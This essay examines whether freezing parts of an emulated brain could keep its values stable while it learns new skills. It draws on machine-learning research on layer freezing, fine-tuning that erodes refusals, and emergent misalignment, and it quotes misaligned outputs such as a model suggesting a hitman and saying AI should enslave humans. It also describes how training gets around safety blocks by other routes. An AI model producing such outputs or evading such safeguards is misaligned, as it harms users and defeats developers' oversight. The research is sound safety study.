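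Freezing the bottom layers raised accuracy on the original people from 11 to 44 percent, while a penalty on changing important weights raised it to only 13 percent. Rehearsing a fifth of the old questions alongside the new material raised it to 77 percent. But the more layers the team froze, the more slowly the network learned about new people. When they gave a language model a series of facts to learn, freezing one layer after the first batch improved its final score from 62 to 71 percent, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51 percent.

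The newest study, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), fits the results with harmful data. It found that freezing layers helped when a few harmful examples got into the training data by accident, but when there were more, freezing failed and the change appeared in the unfrozen layers.

A mask may protect a value from incidental change but fail when the training rewards the opposite of that value. An emulation studying organic chemistry mostly risks incidental change, so the results with harmless data are encouraging for it. The negotiator whose clients reward her for lying is being trained against honesty. Engineers can't always tell these situations apart, because a course in law, sales or management teaches skills and rewards certain conduct at the same time.

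### Locating something and protecting it

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some abilities depend on particular attention heads, the components that let a language model relate one word to another, and are lost when those heads are disabled. But even when an ability depends on certain heads, training can sometimes change it by altering other parts of the network.

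*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, reproduces correctly. For example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", giving that word a probability of 92 percent. When the researchers scrambled the landmark's name, the probability fell to 0.1 percent. They then restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If this brought "Seattle" back, those layers evidently carried the fact.

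The team then overwrote each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer, and repeated this at different layers. The correlation between how strongly a fact was located in a layer and how well editing that layer worked was slightly negative (−0.13) in the sixth layer, which editors normally use, and near zero in most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8 percent.

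Many facts appeared to be in layers 16 to 20, but edits between layers 4 and 9 still replaced them. Freezing layers 16 to 20 to protect those facts presumably wouldn't have stopped an edit at layer 6 from working. This is an inference, since Hase's team didn't freeze anything, but the three-weight network shows how it can happen.

A defender of the proposal could fairly object that the method follows activity, so it may find the layers a fact passes through instead of the weights that store it. The same objection applies to most brain imaging. But even finding the right weights would not be enough to protect the fact, because an edit earlier in the network can change what reaches it and a later edit can override it.

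### Building the compartment in advance

Researchers can decide before training where in a network an ability should go, instead of looking for it afterward. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this with a mask that depends on both the example and the weight, so that different kinds of data change different weights.

In one test, researchers trained a language model so that the word "California" could affect only one of the many numbers that its middle layers pass along. Related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became strongly tied to the same number, although the researchers had not restricted them in this way. They call this absorption. Once one part of the network has learned something useful about a subject, the network also uses it for related examples, which leaves less for other parts to learn from them.

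Another test, of something closer to a motive, used a simulated agent that moved around a five-by-five grid with two goal squares, called diamond and ghost. Its network had one module for each. The trainers could see which square the agent reached in only some episodes, and in those they let only the matching module learn. After training, they ran the agent on the diamond module alone. When the trainers could check 5 percent of squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much checking.

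Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method by calculating the gradient through the whole network as usual and then setting it to zero for the protected weights. While training a small model on Wikipedia, they used this to confine most of its knowledge of biology to one set of weights, which they then deleted. Training on everything else took 6 percent more computing. In smaller models trained on English and Spanish stories, less Spanish leaked into the wrong weights as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

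All this happens while the network first learns, but an emulated adult brain already has its values. Cloud and colleagues think it is very hard to find the precise part of a network responsible for a task after ordinary training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to move knowledge within a model after its basic training. The models used have layers containing many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word.

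The team added new experts and continued training on two kinds of text. Hazardous text could change only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. The hazardous knowledge in the old experts gradually faded because no training reinforced it. When the team deleted the new experts from one model, its score on a test of hazardous biology fell by 48.4 points, while its score on a general test changed by less than 3 points. Some of the hazardous knowledge remained, and the team used a further step to remove it.

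This is the closest thing to a method for an adult brain, but applying it to values would be drastic. Engineers would have to sort a woman's experiences into those that involve honesty and those that don't, then retrain much of her brain on both, letting her existing honesty fade while new neurons took it over. Sorting mistakes would cause the value drift they were trying to prevent. These teams also tested their compartments by deleting them, whereas the proposal requires testing whether a value stays the same when its compartment is frozen and everything around it learns.

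Isolating the new skill would be easier than isolating the values. AI engineers often freeze a whole trained network and train a small added module. An emulation could likewise get extra neurons for chemistry, with every original synapse frozen. Removing the extra neurons would then restore the original connections exactly, which freezing only the value circuits can't guarantee. But while the extra neurons were in place, they would send signals into the frozen brain. Those signals could change its judgments, just as signals from retrained circuits could if only the value circuits were frozen.

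### From networks to brains

Failures carry over from networks to brains better than successes do. Premise 4 makes a general claim, and a network that stops refusing even though its frozen weights haven't changed is a counterexample to the reasoning behind it. The claim might still be true of brains, but some fact about brains would have to support it. The successes, such as the safety layers, depend on how those particular models work, and a brain differs from them in several ways.

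Backpropagation gives every plastic weight its own correction, calculated through the frozen layers. Brains don't seem to have anything so precise. Under a three-factor rule, a synapse changes based only on local activity and a widely shared signal such as dopamine, so learning by trial and error through a frozen circuit could be very slow. Values might therefore last longer in a brain than refusals do in a network.

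That protection has limits, because a brain may be able to learn to work around a frozen circuit. Ganguly and Carmena's monkeys learned to steer a cursor through a fixed decoder in about a week, as far as anyone knows without backpropagation. If a brain does have trouble working around a frozen circuit, it will also have trouble learning skills that depend on that circuit.

The loops in a brain make freezing less secure. A network can keep its first six layers exactly as they were because nothing later feeds back into them. The striatum, by contrast, influences the cortex through other structures, and the cortex sends signals back to the striatum. Suppose a frozen circuit multiplies its total input by 0.5, and that input is an outside signal of 1 plus k times the circuit's own output, returned through plastic regions. The output is then 0.5 / (1 − 0.5k):

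| Strength of the plastic feedback, k | Output of the frozen circuit |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 |

The last increase in k has three times the effect of the first, even though the two increases are the same size and the frozen weight and outside signal stay constant. Engineers could avoid this only by freezing the whole loop, but the loop includes much of the cortex that the emulation needs for learning.

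An artificial network's weights also don't change between training sessions, and it has no excitability or homeostasis to keep adjusting. An emulated brain would keep changing all day, so its frozen parts would have to keep working despite far more change than the few thousand training examples in most of these experiments cause.

The layer with the most influence on refusal also varies between models. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* found that it was the 13th in Llama 3 and the 18th in Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If people differ as much, engineers would have to map each emulation separately.

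Refusal is also much simpler than most of what people value. Developers add it late in training, it usually shows in the first few words of an answer, and researchers can test it with a list of 520 harmful requests. A model that still refuses those requests may have changed in other ways, because narrow training can alter its behavior on unrelated subjects. A person's honesty develops over decades along with her memories, friendships and understanding of other people, so a list of questions can't test it fully.

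## When narrow training changes a network's broader character

Testing a network with a list of harmful requests would almost entirely miss one kind of change. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw that the answer did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as intended, but it also began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code. When a user complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and when another asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

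On eight test questions, 20 percent of the answers were harmful in this way, compared with none from the original model. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50 percent. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley's team picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

This effect is called emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers and users don't want. The effect is different from losing the habit of refusing, because these models still refused most openly harmful requests. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and compared GPT-4o trained on insecure code with GPT-4o trained on secure code. The two versions refused 98.1 and 99.0 percent of the requests in a standard test, respectively. On a test of deception, where higher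 is better, they scored 26.9 and 50.0 percent.

### The apparent purpose of a lesson

In their first paper on the effect, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code but had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class. This prevented the broad change. The team hypothesizes that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers as well as to their content.

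Narrow training may change a model's broader character because training data is evidence about who wrote it. A programmer who slips a flaw into a customer's code without mentioning it is probably careless or malicious, and probably gives bad marriage advice too. A teacher who writes the same flaw as an example for a class is neither careless nor malicious. If a model represents the kind of author it is imitating and uses that representation on every subject, training it on code with undisclosed flaws can also change its advice about marriage.

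Narrow training can change a model's character even when the data contains little evidence about its author. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it write number sequences, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. GPT-4o became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions had the same format as the training data. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that numbers from a misaligned model can pass on misalignment even after researchers filter such numbers out.

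This is a problem for the proposal because a plasticity mask controls where in the brain learning happens, not what the lesson is for. Suppose an emulated woman studies how poisons work. She would learn the same chemistry whether the course was for emergency doctors or for assassins, probably using the same parts of her cortex. If people learn anything like these models do, the two courses could affect her character differently under the same mask.

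### How often it happens

The effect is real but unreliable. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, by having them complete 240 unfinished sentences. They counted a model as affected if training on insecure code made its completions significantly worse than training on secure code did. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, were affected in both training runs. Three others were affected in one run only.

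Their results suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, though the correlation depends heavily on a few very large ones. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size in eight open models of up to 70 billion weights, which they fine-tuned on 13 sets of data. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, and calculated how much of the remaining room for deterioration each model had used up:

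Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is how often the model misbehaved before fine-tuning, and r′ is how often it misbehaved afterwards. If the rate rises from 0.2 to 0.6, Δ is 0.5. The averages ranged from 0.565 for the worst model to 0.001 for the best. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the prompts alone weren't responsible.

In 48 of the 64 layers of the model that hardly changed, the fine-tuning method couldn't alter the parts that pass information from one word to the next. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this may have limited how much training changed the model, but they didn't test the explanation. If they are right, freezing parts of the network worked here by accident, which makes the result relevant to the proposal.

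They also found that the usual eight questions can miss a change. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions but increased discrimination by 0.18 on the Δ scale. Friends who tested an emulation's honesty and kindness could similarly overlook a new prejudice.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

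### Removing a pattern of activity

If a bad character corresponds to a particular pattern of activity, engineers could try to keep that pattern from occurring while the network learns. Nadaf (2026) tried this on a 48-layer version of Qwen2.5 in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

To find the pattern, Nadaf used a model that had not yet been trained to behave badly. The model read the same answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious, so the difference in its activity came from how the speaker was described. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, and in each case a few directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional activity captured most of the difference. The directions for the four subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

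Removing a direction d, of length 1, from a pattern of activity h is simple:

h ← h − (h·d)d

If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model can no longer represent anything along d, while everything else stays as it was. Nadaf did this throughout fine-tuning on reckless advice about one subject, and compared several other interventions:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers without it | Misaligned answers with it |
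|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions from activity during training | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Remove random directions from activity during training | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Remove the directions from weight updates during training | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Add the directions to the original model's activity, with no training | 0.0% | 45.4% |

The last row shows that strengthening a pattern the model already had was enough to produce a bad character, even without bad training. Timing also mattered. When Nadaf removed the directions after training, while the model was answering, only about a third of the misalignment went away.

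A plasticity mask acts on changes in connections, so it is more like Nadaf's weight intervention, which failed, than the activity intervention, which worked. The comparison is inexact because a mask freezes whole connections, whereas Nadaf blocked particular combinations of changes across many connections. The two experiments also had different baselines, since the activity experiment trained seven kinds of weight matrix and the weight experiment only two. Still, the result shows that researchers can know which activity carries a trait without knowing which weight changes will produce it.

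Nadaf also tried blocking the weight changes that misaligned models had in common. This reduced misaligned answers only slightly, from 22.6 to 20.9 percent, and made the model much worse at portraying a bad character on request.

The model was supposed to learn to give reckless advice in one subject. The successful intervention also lowered its score for doing so from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf calculated this score from the same ratings as the misalignment, so anything that made all the answers harmless would have lowered it automatically. The experiment therefore can't show whether the intervention removed a bad disposition or the ability to represent a bad character at all. The difference would matter for an emulated detective, who has to imagine how a fraudster thinks without becoming dishonest herself.

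These results come from one author, one model and one method of fine-tuning. Nadaf also tried to repeat the comparison between insecure code and the same code with an educational purpose, but did not reproduce the earlier result. At the first training step, the insecure code pushed the model towards harmful answers slightly more than the educational version did. But after 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the educational version. So the evidence that purpose matters comes mainly from Betley's larger models.

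### A block that training gets around

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, kept the narrow behaviour while suppressing the broad change, at least for a while. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many separate features. In layer 20 of a 32-layer Llama model, they selected 20 features that could produce misalignment when strengthened in the original model and reduce it when weakened in a misaligned one.

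They then added a penalty to the training loss for each selected feature. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty was:

λ · max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is the feature's current strength, z₀ is its strength in the original model on the same text, and λ scales the penalty. If z₀ is 2 and z rises to 5, the penalty is 9λ. If z falls to 1, there is no penalty, so the model can change freely in the safe direction.

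Ordinary training on bad financial advice made 40 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21 percent. A severe penalty reduced it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. Freezing all the layers after the 20th mostly avoided this. The features also worked for other subjects. Across six, including health, law and code, the penalty cut misalignment by 93 percent on average, while the models' success at the narrow task fell by only about 4 percent.

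All of this was after a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training, the misalignment gradually returned, even under severe penalties. They considered three explanations:

| Possible explanation | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The features no longer meant the same thing | Checked whether the autoencoder still described layer 20 accurately | It did, which counts weakly against this |
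| Later layers had learned to work around the block | Froze layers 21 to 32 and repeated the long training | Misalignment still returned |
| Earlier layers had found other routes through layer 20 | Searched layer 20 for new features that could control misalignment | They found some, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower |

Another test supported the same conclusion. As the misaligned model wrote each word, researchers replaced its activity at layer 20 with the original model's. The misalignment disappeared, so the later layers could still produce normal answers when they received normal input. The problem had reached layer 20 from earlier layers, through features that the penalty didn't cover.

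The first test is the weakest, because an autoencoder could describe the activity accurately even if the features had taken on new roles. But together the experiments make a strong case that a fixed block can fail even when the block itself has no flaw. Training rewarded bad advice, and apparently the easiest way to give it was to become a generally bad adviser. When the penalty closed one route to that result, further training produced it by another, and an emulation's education would last much longer than one pass through 5,900 examples.

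### Learning rate and too much training

Schreiber and Goldstein think the broad change comes mostly from continuing to train a model after it has mastered its task. They saved copies of each model during its 40 training steps and looked for the last copy that behaved no worse than a model trained on secure code. In one run, the largest model had learned 93 percent of the task by step 8 and was still safe, but its behaviour deteriorated sharply soon afterwards. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping at the right time avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the skill.

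OpenAI doesn't give customers copies of a model from partway through training, so the GPT-4o experiment used a lower learning rate instead, 3 percent of the default. The gap in alignment scores between the insecure and secure versions fell 76.5 percent, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7 percent of its skill at writing insecure code. The experiment tested only one reduced rate on one model.

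Lowering the learning rate without adding examples also reduces how much a network learns in total, so if its character changes less, the slower pace may not be the reason. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of pace and total learning by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. Misalignment generally increased as the model's training loss decreased, and no schedule produced a model that behaved much better than another that had fitted the data equally well.

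Both results could be right. A model may write insecure code almost perfectly while it still has much to learn about the exact wording of the examples. Slower training would then give it nearly all the useful skill and much less of everything else in the data.

Stopping training early also has limits. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned before they had learned 90 percent of the material. They think this is because such advice is much closer than insecure code to the harm their test measures. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a good remedy even for code, since their model's coding skill kept improving after the misalignment appeared.

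Stopping training early may also hide a change rather than prevent it. Schreiber and Goldstein told early-stopped models to be evil or gave them similar instructions. One model gave misaligned answers 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a version trained on secure code and 74 percent after full training. But another gave them 43 to 48 percent of the time under several such instructions, almost as often as its fully trained version.

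For an emulation, the total amount of change matters as well as the speed, and is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of lessons. If engineers set the mask to 5 and give a fifth of the usual lessons, her character may change no more than it would at normal speed, but teaching the whole course at that setting could change it far too much. At five times the learning rate, Schreiber and Goldstein's largest model would reach its safe point, normally at step 8, before the end of step 2. By step 8 it would have changed as much as it normally does in all 40 steps.

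A large update doesn't have exactly the same effect as a series of small ones, so the real timing would differ. But engineers would at least have to test the emulation more often as they raised her plasticity, and end each course once she had mastered it.

### Why brains might not do this

The case for expecting the same effect in an emulation is weak, even apart from the general differences between networks and brains. A language model first learns by predicting text from many authors, both kind and cruel. Nadaf suggests that it therefore contains a compact representation of who is writing, and that bad training changes the default author. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues found the effect even in a model that had not been trained as a polite assistant. A person can also imagine many characters, but she has behaved as one of them all her life.

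The lessons also differ. Each of thousands of fine-tuning examples makes the model more likely to produce flawed code as its own answer, and the model can't object. A student who reads about fraud can disapprove of it while learning how it works, which is closer to the case of the model whose user explained that the code was for a class. A trainee who has to practise deceiving customers all day is more like the misaligned models.

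The same training procedure changed one of Domingues's models drastically and another hardly at all, though both are language models built from broadly similar parts. Anyone who couldn't have predicted that difference has little basis for predicting how a human brain would respond.

### Character change during professional training

People have long suspected that professions shape character as well as skill, and medical training is the best-known example. Hojat and colleagues (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Third Year*, gave students at an American medical school a questionnaire about empathy at several points in their studies. Scores held steady for two years and then fell in the third, when the students began to spend most of their time with patients.

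Colliver and colleagues (2010) replied in *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* that the declines in such studies were small, and that low response rates made them hard to interpret. A questionnaire also can't easily distinguish a student who cares less from one who has become more realistic about what she can do for a patient. The surgeon who lost her squeamishness might score lower on it even if she is just as kind as before.

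Even if empathy does fall, the decline is not much like emergent misalignment. The students were tired, had new colleagues to imitate, and were seeing patients suffer. Any of these could have changed them without the content of the lessons contributing. The change also concerned patients, who were the subject of the training.

Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, asked students in two introductory economics classes and an astronomy class what they would do in situations such as finding a lost envelope of money with the owner's address on it. The students answered at the start and end of a term. One economics teacher specialized in game theory and emphasized how self-interest can defeat cooperation. His students moved further towards dishonest answers than those in the other economics class.

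This resembles Betley's comparison, since two groups studied much the same subject with a different emphasis and were then tested on something else. But the students weren't randomly assigned to their classes, there was only one teacher of each kind, and the students only said what they would do with a lost envelope, with no money at stake. The classes may also have mainly changed the students' beliefs about other people. Someone who has just learned to expect selfishness may feel foolish being the only one to return the money.

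## What fixed values would cost, and milder forms of protection

A mask that stopped a student from becoming colder might also stop her from becoming kinder. So even if engineers could find her values and freeze them perfectly, she might have good reasons to refuse, contrary to Premise 5.

### Learning what something is now worth

A rat that learns to press a lever for food while hungry at first presses just as much when it is no longer hungry. It slows down only after it has eaten that food in its new state. Burton and Balleine (2022), in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, call this incentive learning, because the animal has to experience an outcome in a new state to learn what that outcome is now worth.

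In one experiment, hungry rats learned one action that earned food pellets and another that earned sugar water. The researchers then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats worked harder for the sugar water only if they had already had a chance to drink it while thirsty. The same holds for rewards such as warmth and sex.

*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues, 2018) separated enjoying something more from learning that it is worth more. Mice that had gone two hours without food learned to press levers for sugar water. Some then went 16 hours without food and received free sugar water for an hour. The next day they pressed more than they had in training, although the levers no longer produced anything. Mice that were just as hungry but had received no free sugar water didn't show this increase.

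When Baltz's team suppressed activity in the orbitofrontal cortex during the free drinks, changes in hunger still affected how eagerly the mice licked. But the mice did not use the new value the next day. They had evidently noticed that the drink was better or worse than before but learned nothing lasting from it.

Suppressing neural activity is harsher than freezing synapses. In 2005, Wang, Ostlund, Nader and Balleine came closer to freezing them by injecting anisomycin into rats' amygdalas after a food had lost its value. The drug blocks production of the new proteins needed for much lasting synaptic change. According to the review *Memory reconsolidation in aversive and appetitive settings*, this abolished what the rats had learned about the food's new value. The review also notes that anisomycin has other effects on cells, so the experiment isn't a clean test of frozen synapses.

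Parkes and Balleine (2013), in *Incentive memory*, instead used a drug that blocks NMDA receptors. A rat that has just eaten its fill of one food normally prefers the action that earns another. Blocking the receptors in the amygdala before the meal abolished that preference, but blocking them after the meal did not. Blocking them in the insular cortex just before the choice also abolished it. Parkes and Balleine conclude that the amygdala encodes the food's new value and the insular cortex retrieves it.

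Two other findings fit this account. In *Distinct cortical–amygdala projections drive reward value encoding and retrieval*, Malvaez, Shieh and colleagues (2019) found that drinking sugar water briefly raised levels of the neurotransmitter glutamate in the amygdala only when the animal was learning a new value. The review *The drive to strive* describes monkeys that failed to adjust their choices if researchers silenced the amygdala while the animals ate their fill, but did adjust them if the researchers silenced it afterwards.

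Suppose an emulated woman loves coffee, but in her simulated body it causes migraines. Her learned value for coffee is 1, but each cup is now worth −1. With the café rule at a learning rate of 0.2, four cups bring the learned value down to about −0.2, and she stops wanting coffee. With her amygdala frozen, the value may stay at 1. She would remember every migraine and still wake up wanting coffee. She could choose not to drink it, but she would have to make that choice every morning until the freeze ended.

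This is a bigger problem for an emulation than for an ordinary adult, because food, sleep and company may all affect a simulated body differently. If engineers freeze her values before she has tried these things in the simulated body, she keeps values that suit her old one.

### Whether moral growth needs plastic values

People also learn from experience whom to care about. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has grown up believing it is a sin to help a slave escape. He writes a letter that would send his companion Jim back into slavery, then remembers their time on the river together and tears it up. He still thinks he is doing wrong and expects to go to hell for it, but he has come to care more about Jim. If somebody had frozen his value circuits at the start of the journey, he would have had much the same memories and might have sent the letter.

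Huck did not choose this change and would not have endorsed it beforehand. It is value drift by the usual definition, and it is also the best thing that happens to him. So premise 5 can't rest on the idea that value drift is always bad.

The general argument for letting values change is that everyone's values have faults, and people often can't find those faults by reasoning because they reason from the values they already have. Friendship and remorse can correct faults that reasoning misses. If engineers in 1800 had been able to emulate people and fix their values, some slave owners might still be running today, sincerely believing that slavery is right.

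A defender of the mask can reply that much moral growth consists of new beliefs, like the crab-eater's, which the mask doesn't block. But Huck improved even though his beliefs pointed him in the wrong direction. How much moral growth a freeze would prevent depends on how often people improve as Huck did rather than as the crab-eater did, and nobody has measured that.

Goertzel gives a more ordinary example in *Goals That Grow Back*, a 2026 post about AI systems that modify themselves. At 18 he thought he would never have children, because they would distract him from research. He now has five and still has a research career. Philosophers call such choices transformative experiences, because the person who made the choice no longer exists to judge how it turned out. His 18-year-old self would have been a poor judge of a life he had not tried, and so would a saved copy that engineers might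 restart to ask whether it approves of what an emulation has become.

### Freezing for a short time

The best reply to these concerns is that the freeze can be temporary. Freezing a person's values for three weeks during a chemistry course would delay their moral growth by three weeks, which seems a small loss.

Those weeks have to be measured in her own experience, though. An emulation running at 50 times normal speed lives through ten years in about ten and a half weeks. Engineers might think of leaving the mask on that long as one term, but she would be unable to change what she cares about for a decade.

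A short freeze may also postpone drift instead of preventing it. When the engineers return the mask to 1, her value circuits start learning again, with inputs from a cortex that changed throughout the course. If a negotiation course has altered how she represents lying, the circuits may adapt to the new representation. This would happen at normal speed, though, and her friends would be around to notice.

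Goertzel thinks a person's honesty is spread through her perception, habits, memories and relationships, so that if she lost one part of it, the others would restore it. On his theory, she needs enough time between changes for this recovery to bring her back further than the next change moves her away.

Suppose each lesson moves the emulated person 2 units away from her original values, and each night's recovery halves the distance. After many lessons, she settles at 2 units away each morning, because (2 + 2) / 2 = 2. If she has two nights between lessons, each lesson can move her 6 units and she still settles at 2, because (2 + 6) / 4 = 2. But if recovery can undo at most 1 unit a night, daily lessons of 2 units move her 1 unit further away each day, without limit.

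Goertzel's argument is mathematical and concerns AI systems, and he says the experiments have yet to be done. If it also holds for people, breaks between courses might protect values better than freezing them, because a damaged value needs plasticity to regrow.

### Who decides what to freeze

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) considers how ethical issues should affect policy for developing emulations. A Gizmodo article on his views warns that emulations could lack privacy and be open to copying, instant erasure and editing. Freezing synapses is a form of editing that the emulated person might not notice, because a synapse failing to change doesn't feel like anything.

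Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma. To make her safe and useful, her makers erase beliefs they don't like, instil an aversion to reflecting on her own values, and limit her ability to change those values. Bradley and Saad call this last step wrongful stunting, because it would be wrong to do it to a human for reasons other than that person's benefit.

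A volunteer who wants a freeze to protect her own values is in a different position, provided that her consent is real. The biological person can agree before the scan, but the emulation will live with the result, so engineers should ask her too. They should ask before the freeze, because if contentment with her job is among the frozen values, she may go on saying she is content however badly she is treated at work. Bradley and Saad object similarly to relying on Emma's consent to surveillance if her makers first used deception and brainwashing to shape her. Engineers should also set an end date for the freeze, then let her live with normal plasticity for a while before they ask again.

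She should also choose which values to freeze. An employer who pays for the course might like to freeze her loyalty and her willingness to work weekends. A man addicted to cocaine would want his craving left free to change. Neither she nor he can inspect their own synapses, so they depend on the engineers' map of what each circuit does. An independent auditor could read the mask, which is a list of numbers, but would need the same map to interpret it.

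Suppose the emulated person asks halfway through the course to have the freeze on her values lifted, but she had told the engineers beforehand to ignore any such request because the course might corrupt her. Ulysses gave his crew similar orders before they sailed past the Sirens. His crew knew that the song made him beg to be untied, whereas the engineers can't tell whether she has been corrupted or has learned something. They could respect both wishes by stopping the lessons as well as the freeze, since she needs the freeze less without the lessons.

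### Protecting synapses by degrees

Engineers could also let every synapse change, but hold it more tightly the more it matters. Elastic weight consolidation does this in artificial networks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed it to stop a network from losing an old skill as it learns a new one. They add a penalty to the training loss:

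L = L_new + Σ (λ/2) F (w − w*)²

Here w* is the strength a weight had after the old task, and F is how much the old task depends on that weight. The sum runs over all the weights, and λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back to its old strength, with F as the stiffness.

Suppose a single weight has w* = 0 and λ = 1, and the new skill would be perfect at w = 1, with loss ½(w − 1)². Training stops where the pull toward w = 1 balances the pull back toward w* = 0, at (w − 1) + Fw = 0, which gives w = 1/(1 + F). The harm to the old task is roughly ½Fw².

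| Importance to the old task, F | Where the weight settles | Remaining loss on the new skill | Harm to the old task | Harm with no spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

The important weight hardly moves, and the unimportant one gets close to the value the new skill requires. A low mask value can't hold a weight near its old value, because it changes how fast the weight moves but not where it stops. With η = 0.1 and the mask at 0.1, the weight closes 1 percent of the remaining gap at each step, so after 500 steps it has reached 0.99.

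With only one weight, protecting the old task means learning much less of the new skill. But large networks can usually learn the same thing in several ways. Suppose the new skill needs two weights to add up to 1, one with F = 9 and the other with F = 0.1. Training settles with the important weight at 0.01 and the other at 0.90. The network learns 91 percent of the skill and barely changes the important weight.

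Kirkpatrick's team tested the method on handwritten digits, scrambling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task when it learned the second. When every weight had an equally stiff spring, it remembered the first but couldn't learn the second properly. With stiffness set by F, it did well on both. The team also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, capping the score for each game at 1. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1. With the springs, plus some extra memory and settings for each game, the network learned to play several.

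For an emulation, this has a big advantage over freezing a region, because F covers every weight that affects the old behaviour, wherever it is. If learning to bluff changed how a negotiator represents a lie, the synapses behind that representation would also be pulled back towards their old values.

The springs would also keep pulling on an emulation's synapses between lessons, gradually undoing what it had learned. Artificial networks don't have this problem because their weights stop changing when training stops. If F and η are both 0.1, a spring pulls its synapse 1 percent of the way back at every step. After 100 idle steps, only 37 percent of what the synapse had learned would remain. Engineers would have to switch the springs off between lessons to keep her new Mandarin from fading.

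### Measuring importance to values

Results since then have been mixed. A 2025 replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that the method greatly reduces forgetting on digit tasks but slightly impairs learning new ones. In Zheng's experiment with invented biographies, however, a penalty of this kind preserved far less of the old knowledge than freezing the bottom layers.

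Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, applied a similar penalty to language models during fine-tuning. They report up to 50 percent less loss of safe behaviour, with no loss of skill. Their method combines several penalties, so the improvement can't all be attributed to this one.

Das and colleagues calculated F from the loss on the task the model was learning, not from how well it refused harmful requests. They then used 10,000 one-line prompts, half of them harmful, to test whether the directions with high F also mattered for refusal. Even small changes in those directions made the model noticeably worse at refusing. This check is useful, but it was possible only because refusal is easy to score.

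A person's values are much harder to score. Kirkpatrick's network had a correct label for every digit, so its loss on the old task was well defined. Engineers could instead measure how much each synapse affects an emulation's answers to the 200 choices in the earlier test. But if none of the choices involves a promise to a dying father, a synapse that matters only for that promise gets an F of 0. It then has no spring, so the lessons can move it any distance.

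F can also underestimate the importance of values that more than one circuit supports. Suppose either of two circuits is enough to make her return a lost wallet. A small change to one doesn't affect her behavior because the other still works, so both get an F near 0, and learning could destroy both. If Goertzel is right that a person's deepest values run through much of her mind, those values might be the ones F underestimates most.

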